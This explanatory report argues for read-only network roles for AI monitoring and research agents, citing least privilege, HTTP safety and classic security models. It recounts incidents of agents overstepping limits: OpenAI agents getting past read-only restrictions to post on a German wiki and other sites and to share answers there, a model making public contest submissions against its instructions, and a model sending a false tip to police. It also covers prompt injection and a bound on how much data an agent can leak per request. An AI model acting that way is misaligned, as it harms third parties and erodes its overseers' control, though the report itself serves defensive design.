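# Read-only network access for AI monitoring and research agents, and when to allow a write

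## What a read-only network role is

A read-only network role is a set of permissions that lets an AI agent retrieve data over a network but not change anything outside its own workspace. An agent is an AI model that works towards a goal by using tools, such as a web browser or an email search, over many steps. Each use of a tool is a tool call. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) describe how a user states a task in ordinary language and the model keeps making tool calls until it has finished. Companies now give agents a good deal of monitoring and research work, such as watching servers for faults, watching other agents, and reading sources to answer a question. None of that work appears to require the power to change anything.

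### Two agents and their network operations

A monitoring agent reads logs, metrics or other agents' activity and reports what it finds. Picture one that reads a company's service logs, the running record that software keeps of its own activity, and reports a fault. If the company stores those logs in CloudWatch Logs, a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the agent has to do the following over the network:

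- list the collections of logs that exist;
- search them for entries that contain a pattern such as "ERROR";
- start a longer query, fetch its results, and stop it if it runs on too long;
- read a single entry in full;
- fetch metrics, such as memory use, from the machines concerned;
- send what it has read to the model, if the model runs on somebody else's servers;
- deliver the report.

A research agent searches and reads sources, on the web or inside an organisation, to answer a question. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) covers an early commercial one, which searches the web, reads text, images and PDFs, changes course as it finds things, reads files that the user supplies, and writes and runs Python code to analyse data. An agent of this kind has to:

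- send search terms to a search service;
- fetch the pages and documents that look useful, and follow links from them;
- fetch internal documents, where the question calls for them;
- send the text to the model, again if the model runs elsewhere;
- return the answer.

The second list omits running Python because the code runs inside the agent's workspace, the files and memory set aside for it. If the code opens a network connection, that connection belongs on the list.

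Sending text to a hosted model discloses it to another party, even when every other step is a plain read. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) treat permission to read a record as separate from permission to send it to an outside service for processing. An agent can deliver its report without changing anything elsewhere by returning the text to the program that started it, but opening a ticket is a write, which a strictly read-only role does not allow.

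### Watching machines and watching agents

The log-reading agent above watches infrastructure, but other monitoring agents watch AI agents. They read another agent's messages, tool calls and stored state while it works. Cloudflare, for example, a company that runs network services and hosts agents, offers a read-only connection to a running agent. An observer on that connection receives updates to the agent's state but cannot change it, and may call only functions that leave it unchanged. Cloudflare lists audit and monitoring among the uses.

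Monitoring servers and monitoring AI agents differ in what the monitor reads and what it might usefully do in response. A server's logs come mostly from ordinary software, though they often include text that strangers typed, such as the address of a page they asked for. An agent's transcript is largely text that a model composed, so the agent has some influence over what its monitor reads. A server fault usually calls for a ticket or a restart, while a misbehaving agent may call for somebody to pause it quickly. The two monitors would therefore need different write permissions, and a role designed for one will fit the other badly.

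### Requests, credentials and roles

Most of the operations listed above travel as HTTP requests, the messages that programs exchange on the web. Each request starts with a method, a word that indicates the kind of operation, such as GET to retrieve something, POST to submit something or DELETE to remove something. The HTTP standard defines GET and a few other methods as safe, meaning essentially read-only. A request also has a destination, often a body of data, and usually a credential, which is a key or token that identifies the sender. The credential's scope is the set of operations it permits at the service that issued it. Many organisations route all of an agent's outgoing requests through an egress proxy, a server that permits or refuses each one.

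Permissions matter more for an agent than for an ordinary script because of prompt injection, in which an agent reads text and follows it as if it were an instruction. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) lists web pages, PDFs, emails and replies from other programs as the usual sources of such text. OpenAI gives the example of a bug report whose hidden text leads a coding agent to send part of a project's history to an outsider. The person who assigned the task never asked for that, but the agent had the access to do it.

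Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out the principle of least privilege, the principle that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of permissions the job needs. The paper's glossary defines a permission as a particular form of allowed access, such as permission to read as opposed to permission to write.

Applying the principle to an agent takes care because its task can change from one request to the next. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers keep code and discuss faults in it. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, and it needs nothing else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs to write, but it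 still can unless something withdraws the permission. Permissions are easier to set in advance for a monitoring agent, whose task is much the same every day, than for a research agent, which discovers what it needs as it reads.

Administrators seldom set permissions for each agent separately. Under role-based access control, they attach permissions to a role, such as research analyst or compliance reviewer, and assign the role to whoever does that work, person or agent. Del Rosario and colleagues also want to limit an agent, within its role, to the tools its current step requires. They would give an agent the calculator while it works out a total, and the email tool only when the plan reaches the step that sends an email. The list of tools available to an agent doesn't determine either limit, because, as Zhou and Zhang note, an agent may be able to invoke a tool without being authorized to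 use it.

### Four places to define "read-only"

An administrator who wants a read-only agent can draw the line at the tool, the request type, the credential or the destination.

The Model Context Protocol (2026), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's maker label the tool as not modifying its environment. A client program may then skip human confirmation when calling it. The label is only a hint. A dishonest server can attach it to a tool that deletes files, and the protocol's maintainers recommend network controls or sandboxing to anyone who needs a guarantee. They also report that about 17% of users turn on the read-only mode offered by GitHub, another code-hosting site.

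A limit on request type is easier to enforce, since a proxy can check the method of every request. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, users of Codex, the company's coding agent, can restrict it to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which blocks POST, PUT, PATCH, DELETE and all other methods. This works well for fetching web pages, but it would stop the monitoring agent from doing its job, because AWS's sample request for searching a log is a POST, with the search terms in the body and the operation named in a header. Uploading new entries to the same log is also a POST to the same server, so a proxy that checks only method and destination cannot distinguish a search from an upload.

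A credential can permit reads without permitting writes. AWS sorts its services' operations into five access levels: List, Read, Write, Permissions management and Tagging. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon CloudWatch Logs* classifies searching a log and starting a query as Read, and uploading entries as Write. An administrator can also give the agent AWS's ready-made *CloudWatchLogsReadOnlyAccess* role, which lets it list and search logs, and start and stop queries.

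Finally, an administrator can limit access by destination, using an allowlist that permits certain sites and blocks all others. The agent is still not read-only if it can change anything on the permitted sites. OpenAI's preset allowlist for Codex includes GitHub, GitLab and several package registries, where people publish as well as download.

The table shows how four ordinary requests come out under each definition.

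| Request | Tool offered | Request type | Credential scope | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search a log for "ERROR" | Read, if marked so | Write (POST) | Read | Permitted if the log service is listed |
| Upload entries to the same log | Write | Write (POST) | Write | Permitted if the log service is listed |
| Fetch a public web page | Read, if marked so | Read (GET) | Often no credential | Permitted if the site is listed |
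| Comment on a GitLab issue | Write | Write | Write | Permitted if GitLab is listed |

Credential scope looks like the best of the four, since the service that holds the data has classified its own operations, but the labels still need checking. CloudTrail, the AWS service that records activity in a customer's account, also has an operation for starting a query, and there AWS classes it as Write. A more serious case comes from Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. Administrators routinely gave monitoring tools a "get" permission as the minimum for reading, and Kubernetes (2026) acknowledged that this permission also allowed the holder to run commands inside the software on those machines. It also announced the general release of finer-grained permissions, on by default since an earlier version, which let an administrator set up a role that covers only metrics and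 statistics. Kubernetes advises against granting the broad permission, even in its "get" form.

All four definitions approximate the same test, which is whether a request changes anything outside the agent's workspace. For browser agents, Christodorescu and colleagues point to work that checks HTTP messages rather than clicks and keystrokes, because the messages show much more clearly what the agent is doing. That approach relies on the site's own developers to identify which POST requests are searches and which are edits.

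### Inside and outside the workspace

A read-only network role still allows an agent to write to its own storage. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a text file. The role allows the agent to save that file, and it allows a research agent to keep notes and run Python scripts on them. Forbidding these would make the agent much worse at its job without protecting anyone.

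Where the workspace ends depends on the operator's setup. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers make this point about the word "external", which can mean anything outside the company's network or anything beyond the local machine. A folder on the agent's own disk is inside the workspace until another program starts to collect files from it and act on them. Some writes that seem private are outside from the start. If the monitoring agent saves a query in CloudWatch Logs for next time, the query is stored in the company's account, and AWS classes that operation as Write. A sound test is whether any person or program other than the agent and its operator would come across the result.

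### The range of access

Read-only access sits in the middle of a range:

- No network. The agent works on the files it already has. Codex begins here: setup scripts run with full internet access, and then the agent takes over with access off, unless the user has turned it on.
- An offline copy, a stored and indexed collection of web pages that an agent can search without contacting live sites. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* is a product of this kind. It cannot retrieve a page that is missing from the index, and the saved version may be older than the live one. A saved page can also still contain malicious instructions, so an offline copy does not remove prompt injection.
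- Live reading. The agent retrieves current pages or current logs, from anywhere or from an allowlist.
- Live reading with one write path. A write path is one permitted route by which an agent can change something outside its workspace, such as opening a ticket or pausing a job. The comment on issue 745 is another.
- Full access. The agent may send any type of request to any destination, and only its credentials limit what it can change.

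A developer can move an agent between the lower levels of network access with a single setting. In OpenAI's *Web search*, the modes are disabled, cached and live, and the developer can add a list of up to 100 permitted domains. The default is live search with no domain filter.

One agent can also have different access levels for different sources. A research agent might search an offline copy of the web and read its own organisation's wiki live. A monitoring agent normally needs to read a few named services live, because stored copies are less useful for faults that began minutes ago.

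An agent's actual level of access does not always match what its operator intended. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents edited a public wiki from an environment that was supposed to be read-only. Operators also give agents more access on purpose. Cloudflare's *WriteGuard*, a post about the company's internal tools, counts 27 servers that connect its agents to systems such as the company wiki and ticket tracker, up from 13 in April. All of them began as read-only, but staff in engineering, product, design, sales and customer success then began asking for tools that could take action.

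## The case for read-only access, premise by premise

The argument for keeping monitoring and research agents read-only has four premises:

1. The task needs only reading.
2. The agent may make a mistake, or something it reads may mislead it.
3. A mistaken write falls on third parties, and nobody may be able to undo it.
4. An observer that can alter what it observes gives weaker evidence.

If the first premise is true, an operator gives up little by withholding write permission. The second and third concern how often bad writes will happen if the operator grants it, and how much harm they will do. The fourth applies mostly to monitoring, and would matter even if the agent never made mistakes. Together, the premises support a default in which the agent starts without write permission and anyone who wants to add some has to say what it is for.

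### Premise 1: the task needs only reading

Delivering the report is the step most open to dispute, because a report that triggers an automatic action is an indirect write. Suppose a monitoring agent returns the word "failing" to a program that restarts the payment service whenever it receives that word. The agent has no permission to restart anything, but a mistaken report from it would still cause a restart.

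*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) models this problem formally. Two agents "meet" if one can write to a resource that the other can read, or if they can message each other directly. Where they share a resource, the model compares everything the first agent can write with everything the second can read and measures how far apart they are in the organisation's hierarchy of systems, with extra weight for sensitive systems. If the greatest distance reaches a threshold the organisation has chosen, the first agent counts as influencing the second, and the second agent's permissions count towards the first agent's reach. Parisel treats this as a measure of exposure, which doesn't prove that one agent has affected the other.

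The objection is right, and an operator should count any automatic trigger as a write path. But a trigger still lets the agent do much less than a write permission would. The program in the example can only restart one service, and its programmer can limit it to one restart an hour. An agent with its own restart permission could restart every machine the permission covers. If a person reads the report and decides what to do, the agent can still mislead that person, but it can't act without them.

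A research agent raises a different difficulty, because some information is available only to visitors who fill in a form or accept terms. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models took actions on live websites that they should not have taken. In one case, according to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026), a Japanese news report, a model accepted a site's data-use terms to reach the data. Accepting terms may commit somebody, presumably the agent's operator, so a person ought to make that decision. The agent can report that the data exist and what the terms are. It will sometimes return without an answer, so the first premise is true of most research tasks but not all.

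### Premise 2: the agent may err or be misled

Prompt injection is the best-known way for a page to mislead an agent. In Anthropic's own tests of its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time across 123 test cases when the agent ran in "autonomous mode" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The tests date from August 2025, before Anthropic added defences, so current agents may do much better.

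Agents also overstep when nobody is attacking them. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) limits its scope by assuming that an agent exceeds its task only when malicious input prompts it to, but there is now good reason to doubt that assumption.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents choose stronger tools than a task needs. It uses 544 scenarios in eight fields, including databases, healthcare and infrastructure. Each scenario gives the agent a task and six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher ones, and any of the six can do the job alone. Two AI models judged whether each tool was sufficient, and human reviewers then checked the scenarios and discarded the doubtful ones. These checks matter because choosing a higher-privilege tool is not a mistake when the lower-privilege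 ones can't do the job.

During the test, the lower-privilege tools sometimes return a temporary error unrelated to permissions, such as a failed connection. The agent has up to five turns, in which it can retry the same tool, switch to another lower-privilege tool, or move to a higher-privilege one. Yang and colleagues count a choice as over-privileged if the agent had not yet tried a sufficient tool with lower privileges.

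Six of the eleven models tested did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for LLaMA-3.1-8B, both small models that anyone can download, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Errors made a large difference. GPT-5.2 used a strong tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one weak tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Infrastructure, the field closest to monitoring, had some of the highest rates: 46.4% for DeepSeek-v3.2, 14.3% for GPT-5.2 and 7.1% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet.

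These figures don't measure unneeded writes directly. In 99 of the scenarios, the strong tool only exposes more data than the task requires, which a read-only role would not prevent. Other scenarios are more relevant, such as the 91 in which the strong tool makes a lasting change where a temporary one would do. The test was also a simulation with a short list of interchangeable tools, and the models are no longer the newest. Even so, the effect of errors is a concern for monitoring, because a monitoring agent does its most important work while systems are failing, when its read requests are likely to fail too.

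### Whether instructions or training would do instead

Two companies' accounts from 2026 show how instructions to an agent can fail. They matter for an operator who accepts the argument so far but would still rather leave the permission in place, tell the agent not to use it, and rely on training to make it comply.

In the first case, the agent did something its instructions forbade. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work unaided for very long periods, that took on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI's staff had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but under the contest's instructions, entrants were supposed to submit their results to a public GitHub repository. The model got around restrictions on outside access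 to follow the contest's instructions. Those instructions were ordinary text for entrants, and nobody had planted them to deceive the model, but it gave them more weight than its user's instructions.

Anthropic's cases include both kinds. Search Engine Journal reports that in one evaluation the company told Claude Haiku 4.5 to fill in a form and stop before the final submission. The model submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. An unreleased research model submitted a real government form after the practice copy either failed to load or closed by accident.

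In another case, the instructions did not forbid the write. Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide. On 18 July 2026, the model sent the police a tip through the page's form. The tip claimed that the sender had seen somebody matching the description near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. According to Anthropic's account in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that Claude was producing example content and was not trying to deceive anyone, but says this interpretation may change.

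The person who wrote those instructions listed what the agent must not do, and missed something. A read-only role avoids this problem by blocking every write that nobody has specifically allowed. It would very probably have stopped the false tip. On its own it would not have stopped the OpenAI model, which got past an existing restriction, so the role's effectiveness depends heavily on enforcement.

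Neither company's account shows how often research or monitoring agents make unneeded writes. Haiku wasn't doing research or monitoring when it sent the tip, and the OpenAI model was competing in a contest. Both accounts are collections of cases and don't include the number of runs in which nothing went wrong.

Training and better instructions help. Yang and colleagues instructed the agent to prefer tools with minimal privileges and to retry at the same privilege level before moving up. This lowered the rate of over-privileged choices, but the benefit faded as the low-privilege tools kept failing. Training on similar scenarios worked better. It brought Qwen3-8B's rate down to 27.0%, and the three models trained this way kept at least 95% of their scores on general tests. Ordinary safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, helped much less. One model's score for harmful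 behaviour dropped from 41.9% to 6.7%, while its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

Agents may also choose badly because nobody has told them which tools are powerful. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* by running the same 544 scenarios on eight models. Labelling each tool with its privilege cut over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, whereas irrelevant labels in the same format had no such effect. On most models, though, the labels only delayed the move to a strong tool until the agent had tried the weak ones. Combining labels with an instruction worked better, and in the best configuration the agent finished 51.1% of scenarios without a strong tool, up from 18.8%. In the rest, it either used a strong tool or failed to finish.

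OpenAI has a more encouraging result from real use. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training could correct this. It then added a monitor that reviews whole sessions, restored limited access, and saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks before it published. In the same post, however, OpenAI reports that earlier models stopped at a barrier and went back to the user, while the newer one often kept trying, which is a reason not to expect more capable models to be more restrained.

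Training makes bad writes less common but doesn't eliminate them, and the operator can't know in advance which cases remain. Withholding write permission prevents those writes, whatever their cause. When Anthropic reviewed its earlier and more serious security incidents in September, it concluded that they would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. It has since suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its safeguards work. Training is still necessary for what a read-only role can't control, such as how much the agent reads and whether its report is true.

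### Premise 3: a mistaken write falls on third parties

When an agent misreads a page, its operator gets a bad report, but when it writes to somebody else's system, people who never agreed to the task have to deal with the result. The Philadelphia police, for example, had no part in Anthropic's evaluation and did not know it existed.

One objection is that very little harm has followed so far. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of its cases as minimal, and the police confirm that the false tip never reached an investigator and that they found no sign of anyone gaining access to their systems. But the tip got no further because the police's own systems flagged it as spam. Anthropic found it on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) quotes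 the department as saying that the delay was "unacceptable" and that Anthropic had shut down the testing process and added another check for future tests. If the tip had been more plausible, detectives could have spent ten weeks on it before anyone knew that an AI model had made it up.

The objection has more force against small writes inside a company. If a monitoring agent opens a needless ticket, somebody closes it. That is a good argument for allowing tickets, and operators can reasonably treat them differently from police forms. But operators should be careful about calling a write "reversible". OpenAI quickly closed its model's GitHub submission, but even deleting it would not have undone its effects, because several entrants had already seen it and used its method. Six later record submissions cite it. One came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which read the submission and built on it while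 another company was testing the model on the contest.

### Premise 4: an observer that can alter what it observes gives weaker evidence

Suppose memory use on a server climbs for an hour and then falls sharply. If the monitoring agent can only read, an engineer can rule it out as the cause of the fall. If the agent can also restart programs, the engineer has to find out whether it did so before drawing any conclusion. The problem is worse if the agent can edit or delete log entries, since any gap in the log could mean either that nothing was recorded or that the agent removed something.

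Some fixes destroy the evidence of what went wrong. When OpenAI replayed old sessions to test its new safeguards, one model found its commands were hanging and tried to stop every process it had permission to stop on that machine. The command timed out, and OpenAI rated the incident low severity. If it had worked, it would have ended the stuck processes along with the others, leaving an engineer much less to examine.

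Similarly, if a research agent can edit the company wiki, a later run may find the edit and cite it as an independent source.

A fair objection is that a monitor that can only watch is not much use in an emergency. OpenAI's own monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who then decides whether the work should continue. A pause affects the agent being observed but leaves the record up to that moment intact, so little evidence is lost. The premise is strongest against letting a monitor change the record, weaker against letting it restart things, and weakest against letting it pause a session. An operator can also keep a separate log of everything the monitor does, or split watching and acting between two components, an old security practice called separation of duties.

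This premise has less support than the other three. It follows from how people use evidence, and none of the incidents above tests it.

### A secrecy rule for monitoring agents

The four premises lead to denying all writes by default. Two rules from the 1970s instead allow or refuse a write based on what the writer has read.

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed a security model at the MITRE Corporation for the US Air Force to stop secret data from leaking into less secret files. The model gives every program and every file a level, such as unclassified, confidential or secret. A program may read a file only if the program's level is at least as high as the file's. It may write to a file only if the file's level is at least as high as the program's. The second rule stops hidden code in a program from copying secret text into a public file, even if nobody has discovered the code. For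 the same reason, it suits an agent that may be following an injected instruction.

Suppose a monitoring agent reads the logs of a payment service. The logs contain customers' email addresses, so the company labels the logs "restricted", and the agent has to run at that level to read them. It notices a burst of errors and tries to open a ticket that quotes one of the entries. All staff can read the ticket tracker, which has the lower label "internal", so the rule blocks the ticket. The agent may send the same text to the payment team's incident queue, which is also restricted.

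The rule fits monitoring imperfectly, because a monitoring agent's job is to report what it finds. Even a ticket that said only that the payment service had been failing since 14:05 would be blocked, because the rule is based on security levels, whatever the ticket contains. Bell and LaPadula exempted certain trusted programs for such cases. A company could write a small trusted program that takes a service name, a time and an error code from the agent and files the ticket.

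The rule has two other problems that are harder to fix. It protects only secrecy, so it would let the agent write to the logs it monitors, which are at its own level. A strict reading would also stop the agent from sending those logs to a hosted model unless the company gives the model's provider the restricted label too.

### A trust rule for research agents

Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, reversed the rule a few years later in order to protect data from corruption. In his model the levels stand for trustworthiness. The strict version forbids a program to read anything less trustworthy than itself, which would make web research impossible. A more practical version lets the program read anything, but lowers its level to match the least trustworthy thing it has read:

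new level = the lower of (current level, level of the source)

The program may then write only to places at or below its new level.

Suppose a company asks a research agent which version of a software library to use. The agent starts at the same trust level as the company's internal documents. When it reads a forum post, which counts as untrusted, its own level drops to untrusted for the rest of the task. The rule then blocks it from adding a version number to the company's list of approved software, which other programs read automatically. The agent can still save notes in its workspace and return an answer marked as unverified. The rule applies whether the forum post is accurate, mistaken or malicious, so nobody has to work out which.

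The rule is hard to apply here because the company wants to rely on the answer, so a person has to check the sources and update the list. The rule doesn't specify how much checking is enough. Its levels are also crude. A peer-reviewed article and an anonymous comment get the same level because both come from the web, while an internal wiki that anyone can edit may not deserve its higher one. The rule applies to monitoring as well as research, since server logs contain untrusted text from strangers.

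Ji and colleagues built a system for agents along these lines. It labels each agent, tool and database, follows information as it moves between them, and blocks an action, allows it or asks the user. None of the attacks in their tests succeeded, and the agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as they did without protection. The tests covered deliberate attacks, so they do not show how the system would handle an agent that oversteps on its own.

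Biba's rule does not protect secrecy. It allows an agent that has read internal documents to post them on a public forum, because it permits writing to places less trustworthy than the agent. A research agent that reads both internal documents and the web needs both rules. Once it has opened a restricted document and an untrusted page, it may write only to places that are at least as secret as the document and no more trustworthy than the page. In most companies, very few places other than the agent's own workspace meet both conditions, so an agent that follows both rules is nearly read-only.

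## Why a read request can still cause change or disclosure

An agent that never writes still has to send requests to servers that somebody else built. A server's code may change something in response, and whoever runs the server can learn something from the request.

### What the web's standard promises

The idea that some requests only read comes from the HTTP standard, *HTTP Semantics* (RFC 9110; Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022). It describes safe methods, such as GET, as "essentially read-only", meaning that the client doesn't request or expect any change on the server. Reasonable use of a safe method also shouldn't cause harm, loss of property or an unusual burden on the server.

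The definition concerns what the client asks for and can't prevent the server's code from doing something else. The standard therefore makes the site's owner responsible for ensuring that a GET never triggers an action such as a deletion, but some owners don't know about this duty or ignore it. Fielding and colleagues note that a web address can refer to a program that runs whenever somebody requests it, although it is tempting to think of the address as the path to a file.

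Suppose a newsletter's developer makes the mistake of having the "unsubscribe" link take effect as soon as anyone opens it. A research agent that reads a user's email and follows the link to see where it leads will cancel the subscription, even though it sends only a GET request.

Some changes are a normal part of serving a page. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, a reference page for web developers, gives the examples of logging a request and counting it in the server's statistics. Most operators can ignore these changes, though the count matters if a data service charges for each request.

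The standard also causes the opposite problem, as when the log search is sent as a POST. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the standard, describes a new method that carries search terms in the body, as POST does, but is explicitly safe. http.dev's *HTTP Methods* now lists it as RFC 10008. If log services adopt it, a proxy could distinguish a monitoring agent's search from an upload by the method alone. The proxy would still depend on each service to treat a QUERY as a read.

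Millions of harmless requests can also add up to an unusual burden. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, investigated agents that it believes OpenAI operated. *Des agents « voyous » d'OpenAI détectés dans des projets Wikimédia* (Wikimedia Foundation, 2026) reports that the agents sent millions of automated requests to the foundation's public interfaces and crawled millions of pages, mostly on Wikidata and Wikimedia Commons. Greig's *Wikimedia Foundation* (2026) says the agents may have contributed to disruptions of the site earlier in the year. The foundation found no evidence that they had compromised its systems or data. A read-only role doesn't limit the number of requests, so an operator has to do that separately.

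### The DseWiki case

OpenAI's agents made the wiki edits mentioned earlier from a supposedly read-only environment, in the largest known test of whether a restriction to reading works on the open web. DseWiki is a German-language wiki for programmers that anyone can edit, and it had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the agents made their first successful edit on 24 May 2026. They were working on timed research tasks and used the wiki to pass each other answers and links to sources. When a moderator noticed the traffic in June and began deleting pages, the agents responded by creating backups. Visitors from OpenAI's own network began to browse the site on 21 June, and the editing stopped the next day.

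Seetharaman and Satter made this public on 4 September in the Reuters report *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. Their count of more than 15,000 edits came from Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a quantitative trader turned AI researcher. SiliconANGLE gives their team's figures as roughly 17,000 posts on DseWiki and 18,000 across all the sites in its report. *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki*, from the German news agency dpa-AFX, puts all 18,000 on DseWiki. That is probably a mistake, because Centrum.cz's *AI Agenti od OpenAI řádili na německé wiki* also separates the wiki's edits from the larger total. The 15,000 figure is best read as a minimum.

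The researchers traced the edits to OpenAI through circumstantial evidence. About half of the agents had chosen names that suggested a link with the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher", and about 98.5% of the edits came from addresses at Microsoft Azure, a hosting service that OpenAI sometimes uses. OpenAI then removed most of the doubt in a statement on 5 September, which refers to "the 'wiki incident,' where our agents wrote to several internet sites" but gives no count or dates. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* prints the statement in full. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the European Commission confirmed receiving an incident report about the wiki from OpenAI but would not say when it arrived.

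OpenAI has not publicly explained how the edits happened. Satter and Seetharaman's *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* summarises the best available account, which comes from the researchers. The researchers think OpenAI had probably given the agents hard research questions and allowed them to read the web but not to post. The agents got round that restriction because some older sites accepted edits in a form the restriction did not block.

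The number of other sites is much less certain. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a California nonprofit, counted 18 previously undisclosed sites, and Von Arx's group counted 23. All the investigators who spoke to Reuters put the number above ten, but Reuters could not verify each claim, and Von Arx called every estimate incomplete. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, most of the further finds are a handful of posts that nobody has traced to a company. Wikimedia's evidence is firmer because it could check its own records. It found edits it attributes to OpenAI's agents, almost all of them tests on practice pages, and nobody had requested the approval Wikipedia requires for bots.

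If the researchers are right about the restriction, the case shows a weakness in relying on safe methods, whose definition assumes that the client isn't trying to change anything. These agents were trying to, so the form of a request was no longer a good guide to its purpose. An agent cancels a newsletter by accident only through bad luck, but one looking for somewhere to leave a message can try site after site until it finds one that was badly built. On the open web, this kind of restriction therefore fails if the agent can reach even one such site.

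The agents were under unusual conditions. There were a great many of them, they appear to have been in training or testing, and they gained from sharing answers. A single research agent answering an employee's question has much less reason to leave notes for others, so this behavior is probably less common in ordinary use, though nobody has measured how often it happens. An operator who runs many agents on similar questions has less reason to be reassured.

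Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki, told Reuters that its operator had spent hours cleaning up the edits. According to the researchers, the administrator couldn't delete the posts as fast as the agents wrote new ones.

### What a request discloses

Even if every site treated every GET as a pure read, each request would still give its recipient the address of the page, any search terms in that address, the time, and usually the sender's network address.

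Suppose a company is considering buying a small competitor and asks a research agent to investigate the business. The agent reads the accounts, staff page and list of patents on the competitor's website. Anyone at the competitor who checks the server logs can see that a visitor from the company's network read the pages a buyer would read. This can reveal the company's interest even though the agent followed its instructions and no attacker was involved.

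A read request can disclose information even if the agent gets nothing back. On 20 September 2026, one of OpenAI's agents reached an outside chatbot from a training environment despite network restrictions. The Romanian news agency Mediafax reports that OpenAI reviewed its alerts and found that some had wrongly indicated that an agent had not reached the outside world because it had failed to get the information it wanted, although its requests had gone out. To find out what an agent has disclosed, an operator needs to look at the requests it sent, regardless of what came back.

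### An upper bound on disclosure

A defender can work out the most that an agent could disclose through the text of one request. If the agent may fill in *n* characters, and each can be any of *k* symbols, it can produce *k*ⁿ different strings. Choosing one of them conveys

*n* × log₂(*k*) bits.

With 64 symbols (roughly the letters in both cases, the digits and two punctuation marks), each character carries 6 bits. An agent that can freely choose 200 characters can send at most 1,200 bits, or 150 bytes, enough for about 25 words of plain English. If it can only choose one of 1,024 fixed links, it can send log₂(1,024) = 10 bits, or 1/120 as much.

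The table applies this to two pieces of private data. A 16-digit account number takes a little over 53 bits, and a 2,000-character email takes 16,000 bits without compression.

| What the agent may send | Most it can carry per request | Fewest requests for the account number | Fewest requests for the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 free characters | 1,200 bits | 1 | 14 |
| 20 free characters | 120 bits | 1 | 134 |
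| One of 1,024 fixed links | 10 bits | 6 | 1,600 |

A length limit helps protect large amounts of data but does little for short secrets, because the account number still fits into 20 characters. A fixed set of links is much stricter, provided the operator chooses them. If the agent may also follow any link it finds on a page, the author of that page can add to the set, and the 10-bit figure no longer holds.

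Limiting the number of requests helps in every case. With 50 requests per task, an agent that can choose 200 characters freely in each request could disclose at most 60,000 bits, or 7,500 bytes. An agent restricted to the fixed links could disclose at most 500 bits, or about 62 bytes.

These figures cover only the text or link that the agent chooses. The timing of its requests can carry a little more information. An ordinary search carries much less than the maximum because people and models search with predictable words.

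The bigger limitation is that the number of bits leaked doesn't measure harm. One bit can reveal whether the company will bid for its competitor, and 10 bits can identify one employee out of 1,024. No practical limit on requests is low enough to protect a secret that small. The operator has to keep the secret from the agent or prevent the agent from communicating with anyone who might want the secret.

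### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, has a simpler test that doesn't require any calculation. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent all three of these:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or images that an attacker could control;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could be used to steal the data.

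If an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can communicate externally, a prompt injection can make it send the private data to an attacker. There is little to steal if the agent has no private data, and blocking external communication keeps the data where it is.

Willison doesn't expect the model to recognise the attack reliably. ArnoldIT's *The Three LLM Factors that Invite Cyberattacks* (2025) quotes his explanation that models cannot reliably judge the importance of an instruction by where it came from, because everything they read becomes one sequence of tokens (small pieces of text).

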